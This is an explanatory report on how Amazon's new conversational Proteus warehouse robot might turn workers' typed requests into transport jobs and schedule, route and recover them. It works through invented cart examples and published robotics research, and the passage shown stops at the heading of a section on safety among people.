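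*Amazon launches AI worker robot that takes conversational instruction*, a commentary for personnel managers in HRD Australia, argues that specialist software limits a robot to trained operators, whereas plain language makes every worker on the floor a potential operator. The person who gives the instruction would then have to supervise the robot's decisions and correct its errors. HRD Australia expects this to be a new supervisory duty that most warehouse job descriptions don't include and most pay grades don't reflect.

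HRD Australia's warning is fair, but it assumes that Amazon will open the interface to everyone. Amazon wrote only of "employees", and a site could easily let only team leaders use it. HRD Australia also expects the worker to manage the robot's priorities, though Dresser promised that the robot would do that itself. Somebody will still have to notice when the robot gets them wrong. If that falls to whoever typed the request, HRD Australia is right that it's work, and that an employer who counts only completed tasks will miss it.

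Amazon hasn't explained whether the robot can ask a question back. "Conversational" describes how the employee may phrase a request, and doesn't necessarily mean that the robot can reply. Suppose a worker writes "take the cart by the door to packing" when two carts are standing there. The software can guess, refuse or ask which one. Asking is the safest of the three, but it needs some way to reach the worker, who may have walked off. The earlier robot's lights and eyes can show that it is stuck or reassure people nearby, but they can't ask which cart the worker meant. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon gave its puck-shaped mobile robots eyes after employees said they weren't confident that a robot had detected them.

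The software can cancel a job by deleting it before the robot reaches the cart. Cancelling is harder once the robot is carrying the cart, because it then needs somewhere to put it. The robot could carry the cart back, take it to the nearest storage location or wait for another message. Amazon hasn't said which of these the new Proteus would do, or whether one employee could cancel a job that another had requested.

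## How a sentence can become a transport job

Amazon has not published the design of the software that will turn a worker's message into a job for the new Proteus. The closest it has come was in June 2025, when it named vision-language models and "policies that drive robotic actions" without explaining how the two fit together. Researchers elsewhere have built and tested comparable systems for other robots, and their work gives a fair idea of the steps involved and what tends to go wrong.

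A vision-language model takes in pictures and text together and usually answers in text. Given a photograph of a loading door and the question "How many full carts are here?", it might answer "three". Developers train these models on huge collections of images and text, so the models can recognize a cart, but the training doesn't cover which cart is which in a particular building.

In robotics, a policy is a function, often a trained neural network, that takes the robot's latest sensor readings and returns the next movement. The robot runs it many times a second.

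Engineers can combine the two in very different ways. They can have the model translate a request into a form and pass it to conventional planning software, which then directs the robot. They can also build the policy into the model, which then turns pictures and words into movement commands. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting robot failures, describes how developers make this second kind, called a vision-language-action model. They take a trained vision-language model, add an "action head" that produces control signals, and train the combination on recorded robot demonstrations. Amazon's phrase fits either design.

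### Filling in the form

In an invented example, a worker types at 13:10, "Take the three full carts by receiving door 4 to packing station 12 before two o'clock." With the form-filling design, a language model sorts the words into fields. The software then looks up what each field refers to in the building.

| Words in the message | Field | What the software finds |
|---|---|---|
| "the three full carts" | object and number | carts C-2207, C-2214 and C-2231 |
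| "by receiving door 4" | origin | floor spaces D4-A, D4-B and D4-C |
| "to packing station 12" | destination | floor spaces P12-A, P12-B and P12-C |
| "before two o'clock" | deadline | 14:00 today |

The choice of fields matters when software sorts a worker's words into a job. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that turns commands into a fixed format and checks the result against a grammar. Its format for "bringing" something has seven fields, including the thing to move, the source and the goal, but none for a time. If the model's output doesn't fit, the software first tries to keep the valid parts and discard anything unexpected. It could therefore drop "before two o'clock" and produce a valid job with no deadline. A format for Proteus would need a field for everything workers are likely to ask for, and a way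 to show them any words it couldn't place.

Grounding means looking up what the words refer to. Door 4 and station 12 are simple to look up because they are on the map. "By" needs a rule about distance, such as within five metres of the door. "Two o'clock" means 14:00 if the message arrives at 13:10, but if it arrives at 14:20, the time could be a mistake or a request for the night shift.

The carts are the hardest part, because people push them around and their recorded positions may be out of date. A vision-language model could help by counting the carts in a current picture of the door and judging which are full. The picture would probably have to come from somewhere other than Proteus, because a camera on the robot would be less than 20 centimetres off the floor, too low to see a cart's contents well.

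Sometimes the message names a place that isn't on the map. *OpenBench* (2025) tested delivery robots that, in this situation, drive to the nearest part of the address they can find and explore from there. That is reasonable for a robot looking for a front door, but a robot carrying several hundred kilograms shouldn't wander around the packing area looking for station 12. It should check that the station is on the map before it lifts the cart.

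Grounding works much better if the software gives the language model a list of what exists. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested a language model as the planner for a team of simulated robots. When the model had a list of the robots' skills, 96 percent of the actions it chose were ones a robot could do, compared with 51 percent without the list. But the list didn't prevent unsafe commands. Unless separate software enforced the checks, the system blocked none of the faults that the researchers introduced. In one, a rover's coordinates were flagged as corrupt, but an unchecked model would estimate the position from the surrounding text and send the rover anyway.

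The next stage should therefore be ordinary program code with fixed rules. For each cart, it checks that the cart exists, is within the weight limit and hasn't been reserved by anyone else. It also checks that station 12 is open with three free spaces, and that there is enough time for the job. If a round trip takes nine minutes, one robot needs 27 minutes to move three carts, so it can finish in time if it starts at 13:10. If the start is at 13:45, the job is feasible only if a second robot is free.

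The software then asks the worker to confirm. It should show the job it has identified (carts C-2207, C-2214 and C-2231, from door 4 to station 12, by 14:00) instead of repeating the message, because the worker would approve their own words and miss a mistake in grounding. The program should fill in this summary directly from the job, because a summary written by a language model could differ from what the robot was about to do.

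The software issues the transport job only after that. *Autonomous mobile robot operations in production logistics* (Klein and Jeong, 2026) describes real job records from one mobile robot in a laboratory over nine eight-hour shifts. Each job had a type, a requested content, a release time and a due date. A dispatching program divided the 1,382 jobs into 4,815 operations, about three and a half per job, such as driving to a station and waiting for someone to load a box.

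Proteus carries one cart at a time, so the worker's sentence becomes three transport jobs. The first might look like this:

```
job:           T-5081 (1 of 3 from request R-640)
type:          move cart
cart:          C-2207, 310 kg
from:          D4-A, receiving door 4
to:            P12-A, packing station 12
deliver by:    14:00
requested by:  employee 3316, at 13:10
confirmed:     13:11
if blocked:    notify employee 3316
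```

The job doesn't specify a robot or a route, because other software can choose those better than a language model can. For example, in *PIP-LLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model describes what the team of robots has to achieve without naming any robot. An optimization program then assigns the robots, minimizing first the longest trip and then the total distance.

### Four ways the example can fail

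Suppose four carts are standing by door 4. Sorting the sentence into fields won't reveal the problem, because the sentence is still well formed. Grounding will reveal it, because a search for carts near the door returns four and the request mentions three. The records may resolve the mismatch. If one cart is half empty, the word "full" excludes it, and if the fourth cart arrived at 13:12, the worker can't have meant it at 13:10. But if all four are full and were there all along, the robot should ask, because the worker may have miscounted or may want to leave one behind, and the software can't determine which.

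Next, suppose there are three carts but C-2214 weighs 430 kilograms, more than the earlier Proteus can lift. The fixed rules should catch this by comparing the recorded weight with the limit. The software shouldn't give the worker the option to exceed the limit. But the other two carts may be of no use without the third, so the software should report the problem and let the worker choose between moving those two and cancelling the job.

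A language model shouldn't make this decision by itself. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) compared the researchers' own dialogue system with a plain language model on household-style jobs that people and a robot shared, such as packing a gift box. The plain model often gave the robot steps it couldn't perform and failed to turn down impossible requests. It succeeded in 28 percent of tasks, compared with 78 percent for the researchers' system.

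Grounding would succeed even if station 12 were closed, because the station stays on the map when nobody is working there. The fixed rules therefore also have to check the station's current status in the warehouse management system. If it reopens at 13:30, the job can wait. If it's closed for the day, the robot should ask for another destination rather than pick station 11 from the map, because the worker may have chosen station 12 for a reason, such as the kind of box it stocks. The station could also close at 13:25, with one cart delivered and another on its way, so the software needs to repeat the check before every trip.

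A second worker asking for the same carts is harder to handle. If the second request came at 13:05, the software will find the carts already reserved. But if the two messages arrive within a second of each other, both can pass the checks before either becomes a job. When the software issues a job, it therefore has to check and reserve the carts in a single step that no other request can interrupt, as an airline's booking system does with the last seat. If both workers want the carts at station 12, the software only needs to tell the second worker that they are coming. If the destinations differ, a team leader or a priority rule has to decide, because each worker would probably confirm their own request if asked.

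### Choosing the question

When the robot has to ask for clarification, it needs a question that resolves the ambiguity quickly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) describes a robot that chooses its question partly by information gain, the amount of uncertainty an answer is expected to remove.

If the worker wants to leave one of the four full carts behind, and each is equally likely to be the one, there are log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which cart should stay. Here are some questions the robot could ask about that cart.

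- What colour is its label? If two labels are yellow and two are white, the answer halves the possibilities. That is a gain of 1 bit, and the robot will need a second question.
- Is it the one with the torn label? The chance of a yes is one in four, so the expected gain is ¼ × log₂ 4 + ¾ × log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits.
- What is its number? Every cart has a different number, so the answer gives the full 2 bits.

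By this measure, the cart number is the best thing to ask for, but the worker may have to walk over to read it. Terashima and colleagues therefore also considered how easily a person can answer. In a test with 120 scenes, their method identified the right object 88.5 percent of the time. For carts standing in a row, it would probably be best to ask about position. "Which one should stay, counting from the door?" also gives the full 2 bits, and the worker can answer it at a glance.

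If a question takes 20 seconds of the worker's time and fetching a cart back from the wrong place takes 15 minutes, asking saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above 20/900, or about 2 percent. This assumes that the answer prevents the mistake. A guess among four equally likely carts would be wrong 75 percent of the time, so the robot should ask.

Experiments support having robots ask about unclear requests, within limits. *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction* (2025) added a model that detects ambiguous requests and asks the user about them, and a real robot's average success rate rose from 69.6 to 97.1 percent. But *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that help people over many days, found that frequent questions didn't reliably improve the results, and that methods that held back too much often learned too little. A warehouse worker who gets a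 question after every message will soon start tapping "yes" without reading, which would make the confirmation step useless as well.

### Form-filling in practice

Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test to the cart example, described in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*. They gave a simulated fleet of 20 robots commands such as "Move cargo from Security to Admin." A language model wrote a plan in a fixed format, code checked and sometimes corrected it, and a conventional planner worked out the paths. SayCan (2022), an early system that they discuss, also tied a language model to what a robot can do. The model estimated how useful each of the robot's skills would be, and a separate estimate covered whether the robot could carry out that skill at that moment.

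The researchers first tested the plans without running any robots, giving each model five attempts at each of 44 test cases. Five fairly small models running on a local computer passed between 70.0 and 87.3 percent of their attempts, and four models hosted by outside services passed between 89.5 and 93.2 percent. Of the local models' 259 failures, 82 involved robots driving in formation, which matters little for a cart robot. Another 81 had the wrong plan structure, 34 were unreadable, 34 failed a check on the destinations, and one had a wrong robot number.

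Forcing a model to use the right format didn't reliably fix the structural errors. It lowered one local model's pass rate from 87.3 to 19.1 percent and raised another model's from 70.0 to 77.7 percent.

A plan can also pass the checks and still be wrong. One of the tests checked which robots the model had chosen and how many destinations it gave, but not whether they were the ones requested. In a simulation, an operator asked for a column of robots, but the model planned a side-by-side row. The plan was valid, so the checks accepted it and the robots lined up in the wrong shape. The main weakness of form-filling is that rules can detect a station that doesn't exist, but not a real station entered by mistake, such as 21 instead of 12. Only the worker can spot that error.

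The simulations produced two more errors that could easily happen with carts. In three of 13 runs directed by a language model, the saved plan sent a second robot to a pickup that another robot was already handling. Tuzov and colleagues wrote a fixed rule that removes the extra robot. In another run, the software reported that all the robots had arrived while one requested robot was still at its starting point, because a change of plan had dropped it from the list. In the example with the overweight cart, a carelessly written program could likewise report "all carts delivered" after delivering only two.

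All 18 simulation runs in the main results completed their tasks, but two of them replaced runs that had stalled with four of five tasks done, before the researchers added the rule about duplicate pickups, so 18 out of 18 isn't a success rate. For a five-task mission, the language step took an average of 9.5 seconds with a small model and 31.6 seconds with a large one, a delay that a worker waiting to confirm a request would notice.

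Simple requests may not need a model. In *A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots*, Abaza, Staicu and Doicin (2026) tested two real robots in one building. Their software first tries to match an instruction to the map with fixed rules and calls a vision-language model only if that fails. The rules settled 112 of 216 decisions, each in under a millisecond.

The results were much worse for instructions that were new to the system. The researchers wrote 28 of them, along with the acceptable answers, and sealed both before the test. The robot chose an acceptable destination 17 times and a wrong one six times. The software couldn't read the model's reply three times. In the other two cases, the robot drove off when it should have asked a question, and it asked no questions in the whole test.

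One of those two instructions was "Where is the H sign?" The map had no H sign, and the robot went to a spot where it had probably detected a stop sign, apparently because the word "sign" matched. The fixed rules allowed this partial match, and the model wasn't involved. In a separate set of trials, a rule prevented the quick match from being used for any instruction that excluded a place. In those trials, 22 of 39 decisions ended in a request for clarification, and the robot never went to a forbidden place. It seems safer to specify when the robot should ask for clarification than to rely on a model to detect its own uncertainty.

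These numbers probably understate what Amazon could achieve, because Abaza and colleagues used a small model with 4 billion parameters and gave it some deliberately vague instructions ("Where can I refresh?"). A message with a door number and a station number is easier to interpret. In *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026), frontier models matched people's requests to the right robot skill 89 to 94 percent of the time and worked out which robot the person meant 83 to 89 percent of the time. Even at 94 percent, about one request in 17 goes wrong, which is too many to skip the confirmation step.

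### From pictures straight to movement

A vision-language-action model doesn't need the form. *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading* (Oishi and Ito, 2026) describes one built at Toyota's central research laboratory for a one-fourteenth-scale forklift. When an operator names a colour, the forklift takes a pallet from a toy-sized truck, backs out, looks for the zone of that colour and puts the pallet down there. The model receives two camera images, the instruction, and the forklift's speed, turning rate and fork height, and outputs throttle, steering and fork commands.

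The researchers started with a model that others had trained mainly on robot arms. They trained it further on 9.38 hours of simulated forklift driving and 0.8 hours of real driving by a person with a joystick. They also trained it to name the step it was on, such as picking up or backing out. This version succeeded in all 18 trials. The researchers also tested three other versions 18 times each. The one trained without simulated driving succeeded nine times, and the one trained without real driving never succeeded.

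The version that hadn't learned to name its step succeeded only seven times. It most often failed by taking the pallet to the wrong colour zone or another unintended place. In a warehouse, the same error would leave a cart at the wrong station, with no written job to check the delivery against.

Succeeding in all 18 trials is a good result, but a system that fails one time in ten would still do so 15 percent of the time (0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). The task was also narrow. Apart from an order to wait, the operator had only one instruction to give, in which only the colour changed. Oishi and Ito write that the trials don't show how the system would perform with other layouts, pallet positions or wordings.

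For *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, Salimpour and Hazara (2026) at Nokia Bell Labs trained four vision-language-action models and one simpler imitation-learning system to drive a wheeled robot, mostly in simulation. Each takes camera pictures, the robot's state and an instruction, and returns a forward speed and a turning speed.

The best of them, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, succeeded in more than about 70 percent of the trials with new surroundings and camera angles. The models had far more trouble with changes to the instruction. None of the five did well with distances that weren't in the training data, such as "Move 2.5 meters forward", and all of them had difficulty with new target objects. When the researchers asked for familiar objects in a new order, only π0.5 showed much ability to follow it, and it didn't always finish the sequence.

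None of the five reliably kept track of where an object was after it left the camera's view. Oishi and Ito had a similar problem, because their model uses only the current pictures, which hardly change while the forklift is inside the truck. They solved it with a hand-written rule that switches the instruction from picking up to putting down once the forks pass a certain height.

A model without memory would have serious trouble with the three-cart job. After the second delivery, the robot has to return to door 4 for one more cart and then stop, but the model can't tell from a picture of a packing station whether the robot has delivered two carts or three. A program with a list of jobs avoids this problem by crossing off each job when it's done.

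### Why the form suits carts better

Most of what can go wrong with a cart request isn't visible to a camera, which can't detect a two o'clock deadline or a colleague's reservation, or precisely measure a weight of 430 kilograms. The warehouse's records already contain this information, and the software can check a request against them once it is in a form. The form is also filled in before the robot moves, so the worker can correct it. A vision-language-action model works out its movements only as it goes. Oishi and Ito's model predicted 0.4 seconds ahead, which is too short to show a worker whether the cart is going to station 12.

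The earlier Proteus can also plan a route, get under a cart and put it down in the right place. Amazon would gain little by replacing these skills with a model that has to relearn them from demonstrations. Lack of data wouldn't be the obstacle, since robots at 25 sites could supply far more than 0.8 hours of driving.

The form makes the robot dependent on accurate records, and it handles only the kinds of request that its designers thought of. Still, it's wise to have the language model fill in one form and then hand over to ordinary software, because this avoids much of the error that accumulates when a model carries out many steps. *Eluna* (2026), a paper on a language-model agent for warehouse operations, found that an off-the-shelf model did much worse on complete procedures than on separate tasks for this reason.

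Direct control is more attractive when the difficulty is physical and hard to describe in the fields of a form, such as a cart that has a jammed wheel or stands at an angle against a wall with plastic wrap hanging from it. Amazon could keep the form for deciding what goes where and train a policy for such cases, though Oishi and Ito haven't yet tried the comparable forklift manoeuvres, such as nudging a stuck pallet free.

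That would use both of the components Amazon named in 2025. But the phrase may have referred more to other robots. One of Amazon's two sample commands that year called for a robot arm, and researchers have developed vision-language-action models mainly for arms.

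## Which jobs it is meant to do and what it decides by itself

Once a transport job has a cart, a destination and a deadline, Amazon expects the new Proteus to work out which robot should take it and what should wait. Amazon also wants the robot to do more kinds of work than the earlier Proteus, in parts of the building where trips are harder to plan.

### The jobs Amazon has named

Amazon gave three examples of jobs for Proteus in June 2026: carrying containers as they arrive at a site, transferring them between workstations, and helping employees in fulfillment centers and delivery sites. It didn't define "container", which could mean a single tote or a cart of them. If the new robot still drives under its load and lifts it, somebody would have to put a tote on a cart or similar frame before the robot could move it.

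Arriving containers also start in a dock area, so the new part of the job is mostly what happens after they leave it. The earlier Proteus collects carts from Cardinal, which has already sorted the packages by destination. Containers on an arriving truck come from another site, which may have packed them unevenly and loaded them in whatever order suited the truck. The software has to match each container to a record before choosing a destination, and the robot then has to leave the dock and cross areas that people have arranged around their own work. People would presumably still unload the truck, since Amazon doesn't mention the robot entering trailers, and they would still open the containers and check the contents.

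In August 2022, Vision Systems Design reported that Proteus would begin with carts in the outbound area, but that the goal was for it to bring them directly to employees at workstations. Nearly four years later, Amazon was presenting workstation delivery as a job for the next version.

One difficulty is stopping in the right place. The earlier robot uses targets on the ground to line up with its storage locations, as Wessling described in *How Amazon developed precision autonomy for Proteus AMR*. Dartford has more than 200 workstations on each of its four floors, so with one target per station it would need over 800 targets, unless the new robot can work without them. Moving between floors is another difficulty. A robot that can work "anywhere items need to be moved" would have to ride a lift, and Amazon hasn't mentioned lifts, though a site could keep separate robots on each floor instead.

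Vision Systems Design warned that most existing warehouses don't have aisles wide enough for robots of this kind, and that building wider ones may not be worth the cost. The carts must fit, since people already push them between workstations, but a robot needs enough room to let others past safely without help, while a person can tuck a cart into a gap. People still fill the cart, empty it and pack the orders.

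The third example, helping employees, is the vaguest. It could mean moving a stray cart in an aisle or almost any other object on wheels. At delivery sites, parcels have to be ready when the vans leave, so many carts are probably due at about the same time, with quiet stretches in between. Each site has its own layout and needs its own map. Amazon hasn't specified which carts the robot would move at these sites. People would still load and drive the vans.

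An Amazon job advert on AbilityLinks is consistent with this wider role. The job is for an engineer on the autonomous mobility team, who would help the robots work in new environments and for new uses. But the advert doesn't name the new Proteus, and it describes work that Amazon wants done and may not have finished.

None of the announced jobs involves handling individual items, which is work for people or robots such as Vulcan. The new Proteus could carry a cart that STARK has filled, but it isn't meant to remove items from the cart. Amazon expects employees who no longer have to push carts to spend more time on managing inventory flow and on quality control.

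### Which job comes first

Dresser claims the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing", meaning which job comes first, which path to take through the building, and when to start and arrive. *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* (2025) lists priority rules, path planning and task allocation among the day-to-day decisions in a robotic warehouse. Task allocation, the choice of which robot does which job, is missing from Dresser's list, but it can't be separated from priority in a building with more than one robot.

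The usual way to assign jobs is to give every pairing of robot and job a score, then choose the combination with the lowest total. The score can include driving time, lateness or both. In an invented example, one waiting cart has to reach a truck within 9 minutes and another has to reach a workstation within 25. Robot A is 3 minutes from the truck cart and 2 from the workstation cart. Robot B is 6 minutes from the truck cart and 5 from the workstation cart. Carrying either cart to its destination takes 4 minutes.

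The obvious rule is to send robots to the nearest cart. Robots A and B are both nearer to the workstation cart than to the truck cart, but A is closer to it than B is, so A takes it and B takes the truck cart.

| Assignment | Truck cart arrives (due at 9) | Workstation cart arrives (due at 25) | Driving without a cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to workstation cart, B to truck cart | minute 10 | minute 6 | 8 minutes |
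| A to truck cart, B to workstation cart | minute 7 | minute 9 | 8 minutes |

If A takes the cart it can reach soonest, the truck cart is a minute late. The other assignment meets both deadlines.

The robots drive equally far either way. *Bi-Layer Ant Colony Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Routing* (2026) describes a method that minimizes the fleet's total travel distance, which would not favor either assignment if the robots drive at the same speed. The software also needs a penalty for lateness. If each minute late counts as much as 10 minutes of driving, the first assignment totals 8 + 10 = 18 and the second totals 8.

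People have to choose that penalty in advance, even if the software then applies it thousands of times a day, and their choice can change the result. Suppose B is 9 minutes from the workstation cart instead of 5. Meeting both deadlines now takes 12 minutes of driving without a cart, compared with 8 for the assignment that makes the truck job late. The software would let the truck wait if the penalty were 3 per minute late, because 8 + 3 is less than 12, but not if it were 5. Delaying a truckload of parcels by a minute is surely worse than 4 extra minutes of driving for one robot, but at a workstation with plenty of work in hand, a minute may not matter at all.

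If a worker reports a stray cart without giving a deadline, the job never counts as late, so a steady supply of truck jobs can keep it waiting all day. A common remedy is to make a job more urgent the longer it waits. The software could also ask the worker for a deadline, though many people would probably say they want the job done immediately.

The order of jobs matters even with one robot. If A takes the truck cart first, it finishes at minute 7. It can then spend up to 14 minutes driving to the workstation cart and still deliver it by minute 25, which leaves B free for other work. If A takes the workstation cart first, it finishes at minute 6 and misses the truck deadline, because only 3 minutes remain and carrying the truck cart takes 4, not counting the drive to reach it. *Bi-Layer Ant Colony Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Routing* therefore treats the choice of robot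 and the order of its jobs as one problem.

With two robots and two jobs, a program can compare both possible pairings. Ten robots and ten jobs have 3,628,800 possible pairings, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. The problem becomes much harder when each robot has a queue of jobs and a choice of routes. The review *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* notes that solving all of this together is practical only for a few robots and tasks and a map with a few dozen points. Software for a large building has to divide the problem up, and the resulting plan may not be the best one.

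### Which way to go

To find a route, the software represents the building as a network of junctions joined by stretches of aisle, each with a travel time. The 4-minute carry in the example is the result of searching this network.

Suppose A has picked up the truck cart and can take either of two routes to the truck. The main aisle takes 2 minutes to junction P and 2 more to the truck. The side aisle takes 1 minute to junction Q and 4 more to the truck. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook method, always continues from the unchecked junction that is quickest to reach. It starts with Q, which gives a 5-minute route, then checks P and finds a 4-minute route. No remaining route could be shorter, so the search ends. A variant called A* (pronounced "A star") also estimates how far each junction is from the destination, so it spends less time on junctions that lead the wrong way.

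The shortest route for one robot may not suit another. A robot carrying a cart needs room for the cart's full width and height, while an empty Proteus is low enough to pass beneath parked carts if Amazon allows it to. Travel times also change during the day, so an aisle that takes 2 minutes at 10:00 may take 4 when people fill it at the end of a shift.

A route through the network is only a rough plan. The robot needs fresh sensor readings to steer along it and get around obstacles, such as a box recently left on the floor. In the 2022 talk that Contreras reported, Taylor, who led the earlier Proteus programme, said that if her team did its job right, the robot would usually steer around an obstacle before getting close enough to trigger a safety response.

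### When to start and when to arrive

The deadlines in the example also determine how long each robot can wait. A needs 7 minutes for the truck job, so it has to leave within 2 minutes. B needs 9 minutes for the workstation job and could wait 16 minutes.

A robot should sometimes wait before leaving. If the workstation has no free floor space until minute 15, a cart that arrives at minute 9 will stand in the aisle for 6 minutes. B should set off at minute 6, or do a short job first. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* therefore defines a transport task with two time windows, one for reaching the starting point and one for reaching the destination, each with an earliest and a latest time. A message such as "before two o'clock" gives only one of these four times, and the software has to get the rest from the building's records or leave them open.

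Robots also have to share the floor. In many systems, software reserves each stretch of aisle for one robot at a time. Suppose the last stretch to the truck is too narrow for two robots to pass. A needs it from minute 5 to minute 7, but B, heading for the workstation cart, would drive through in the opposite direction from minute 4 to minute 6. Without a reservation, they would meet partway and one would have to back out.

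If A gets the aisle first, B waits at the far end until minute 7, reaches its cart at minute 9 and delivers it at minute 13, still 12 minutes early. If B goes first, A waits until minute 6 and reaches the truck at minute 8. Both jobs would still be on time, but the truck job would lose half of its two-minute margin. The software should therefore give A the aisle, so priority affects the timing as well as the choice of robot.

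A common way to do this is to plan for one robot at a time and treat every earlier reservation as an obstacle. This is fast, but the robots planned last get whatever routes are left, and the software may miss a better plan. The reservations also need some slack, because a robot may slow down for people. With too little slack, one late robot delays all the robots behind it, and with too much, robots wait for empty aisles.

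Travel times based on experience help with this. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* points out that if a route regularly takes longer than planned, the scheduling software has to receive that information, or it will keep allowing too little time. In the example, if the main aisle takes 5 minutes instead of 4, A's margin is only 1 minute. If it takes 7, the truck job will be late with either robot unless A uses the side aisle.

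### Robot or fleet software?

To choose well in the example, the software needs both deadlines, the positions of both robots, the state of the aisles and the free space at the workstation. Robot A can't measure most of this with its own sensors. Suppose each robot had the list of jobs but no information about the other, and took the most urgent job. Both would select the truck cart. If B claimed it first, the cart would arrive a minute late, even though A could have delivered it on time.

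So the robots need information from across the building, but one central computer doesn't have to make every decision. Another established method is an auction, in which each robot calculates how soon it could finish a job and bids that time. A would offer to deliver the truck cart at minute 7 and B at minute 10, so A would win. Robots can run much of an auction among themselves, but they would still need the deadlines from the warehouse management system and a reliable network for the bids.

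Amazon has not said where the new Proteus's decisions are made. Dresser's "it" seems to refer to one robot, but the same announcement also calls the new Proteus "the new system" and "the system", which could include software running elsewhere in the building. If so, his sentence could be accurate even if the robot itself never compares two jobs.

Amazon's job adverts suggest that fleet software sets the priority of Proteus's jobs. In 2026 Amazon advertised for a manager to lead its Fleet Management team, whose software "decides what every robot does next". A companion advert for an engineer mentions services that "turn arriving work into tasks". Neither advert names Proteus, but both come from a group that runs fleets of autonomous robots, and the manager's advert describes the robots working alongside people. Amazon would be unlikely to build this software and then let each new Proteus choose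 its own jobs.

It is less clear whether Proteus chooses its own route. In the article written in the voice of the earlier Proteus, Amazon wrote that the robot is free to choose its own path, while a central controller gives the larger Titan robots their paths. But an Amazon job advert that names Proteus is for a team that works on "multi-robot route planning and coordination" for fleets of thousands. In 2023, Pecora's *PostDoc position in Multi-Robot Planning and Control at Amazon Robotics* advertised a research post that would use Proteus robots, in a team concerned with coordinating large fleets in tight spaces. These teams would have little to coordinate if every robot picked its own route.

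Both descriptions could be true if different software handles different stages of the trip. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* describes a common arrangement in which schedules are planned hours ahead, decisions such as whether to overtake are planned a few minutes ahead at most, and exact movements are planned a few seconds ahead. Fleet software might send robot A down the main aisle and reserve the aisle, while the robot decides whether to pass a box on the left or the right. This would fit the onboard motion planning mentioned in Amazon's *SDE II, Cloud Robotics, Autonomous Mobility*, and the robot could still avoid a box if the wireless network failed.

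Amazon has experience with central planning. Amazon Science's *Amazon’s tiny robot drives do the heavy lifting* describes a planner that schedules several storage robots when an order has more than one item, and *DeepFleet* (2025) presents AI models that Amazon trained to help coordinate its robot fleets. Fleet software will therefore most likely set the new robot's priority and most of its timing, and share the choice of route with the robot.

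If so, Dresser's promise is less of a change from the earlier Proteus than it sounds. Workers didn't have to set that robot's priorities either, because the building's software did. The harder new task is fitting individual workers' requests among the jobs the software has already planned. A worker at a station can't be expected to know about a truck at the other end of the building, so it makes sense for software to decide whose cart comes first. But a worker whose request has dropped behind three truck jobs needs an expected arrival time and perhaps a way to object, and Amazon hasn't mentioned either.

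### Blocked aisles and stopped robots

Suppose robot A is carrying the truck cart down the main aisle. At minute 5 it reaches junction P and detects a pallet blocking the aisle ahead. It can wait or turn back. Turning back would take 2 minutes to the start, 1 to junction Q and 4 to the truck, so the cart would arrive at minute 12, three minutes late. If A waits and somebody moves the pallet within 2 minutes, the cart will still be on time.

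The right choice depends on how soon help will come, which the robot can't measure. Fleet software could alert a nearby worker and send the robot an estimate based on the response. It could also have prevented the problem if another robot had reported the pallet before A picked up the cart at minute 3, because A could then have taken the side aisle and arrived at minute 8. Route-finding methods such as D* suit this situation because they recalculate only the part of a route that a change affects.

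*Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* describes six robots that carry mufflers about 150 metres to the assembly line in a Volvo truck factory, making up to 130 trips a day. The researchers deliberately kept the robots' behaviour simple. The next free robot takes the next request and follows a route on a road network that people drew by hand. If something is in the way, the robot slows down or stops, but it never leaves its route to go around it. Workers have to keep the route clear.

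That works with six robots and one kind of job, but in a larger fleet, a stopped robot can hold up many others. Tom Brennan, president of the machine-vision company Artemis Vision, told Vision Systems Design that robots stopping for obstacles create choke points, because "people leave things around the warehouse". If a robot stops for 5 minutes in a narrow aisle and another arrives behind it each minute, four more robots will be waiting when it moves. The five robots are delayed by a total of 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 minutes. Fleet software can reduce the delay by sending later robots another way as soon as the first one stops.

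Amazon's floor monitors keep the earlier robot's area clear. A robot that works throughout the building has a much larger area, so Amazon will need more monitors, or other employees will do some of the monitors' work. The areas around workstations will probably need more attention for their size than other areas, because people there constantly open containers and set things down.

The robot can itself become an obstacle if it stops with a cart raised on its back, because the cart's wheels are off the floor and a worker can't simply roll it away. A person may then have to take over, like the worker near Nashville whom Del Rey saw steering a stalled robot with a joystick. Del Rey called the robot one of the "giant hockey pucks", which could describe either Proteus or Pegasus, a smaller robot that carries single parcels in a fenced area. Amazon presented the task as an example of the new jobs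 robots create. The case shows that in 2024 Amazon had a way for a person to take over from at least one kind of mobile robot, but not how often this happened.

Volvo's robots have a button on the handle that switches them to manual so that a worker can move them out of the way. When the worker switches one back, it returns to its route by itself. Two months after the trial, the researchers questioned four operators and four drivers. The operators mostly found the robots useful, but the drivers complained of delays, unclear behaviour and a lack of training. The researchers also found uncertainty over who had authority. Similar uncertainty could easily arise with the new Proteus if one employee has requested a cart, another finds the robot in the way and a third has the joystick.

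After someone takes over the robot, the fleet software still has to release the robot's reserved aisles, warn the other robots and find another way to move the cart. In the example, if A breaks down at minute 1, before it reaches the truck cart, B can't deliver the cart on time. Even if B had headed for it from the start, it would have delivered it only at minute 10. But an employee could push the cart in the 8 minutes left before the deadline. Brennan said that robots of this kind move more slowly than people, so pushing the cart should take less than the robot's 4 minutes. That leaves at least 4 minutes for somebody to get to the cart, provided the software alerts them as soon as the robot stops.

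## How it works safely among people

The earlier Proteus carries hundreds of kilograms across floors where people work, so it has to detect them, leave them room and stop in time. Amazon and one of its suppliers have described much of how it does this. They have published nothing comparable about the new Proteus, although Amazon wants it to work in more crowded parts of the building.

### Detecting people and leaving them room

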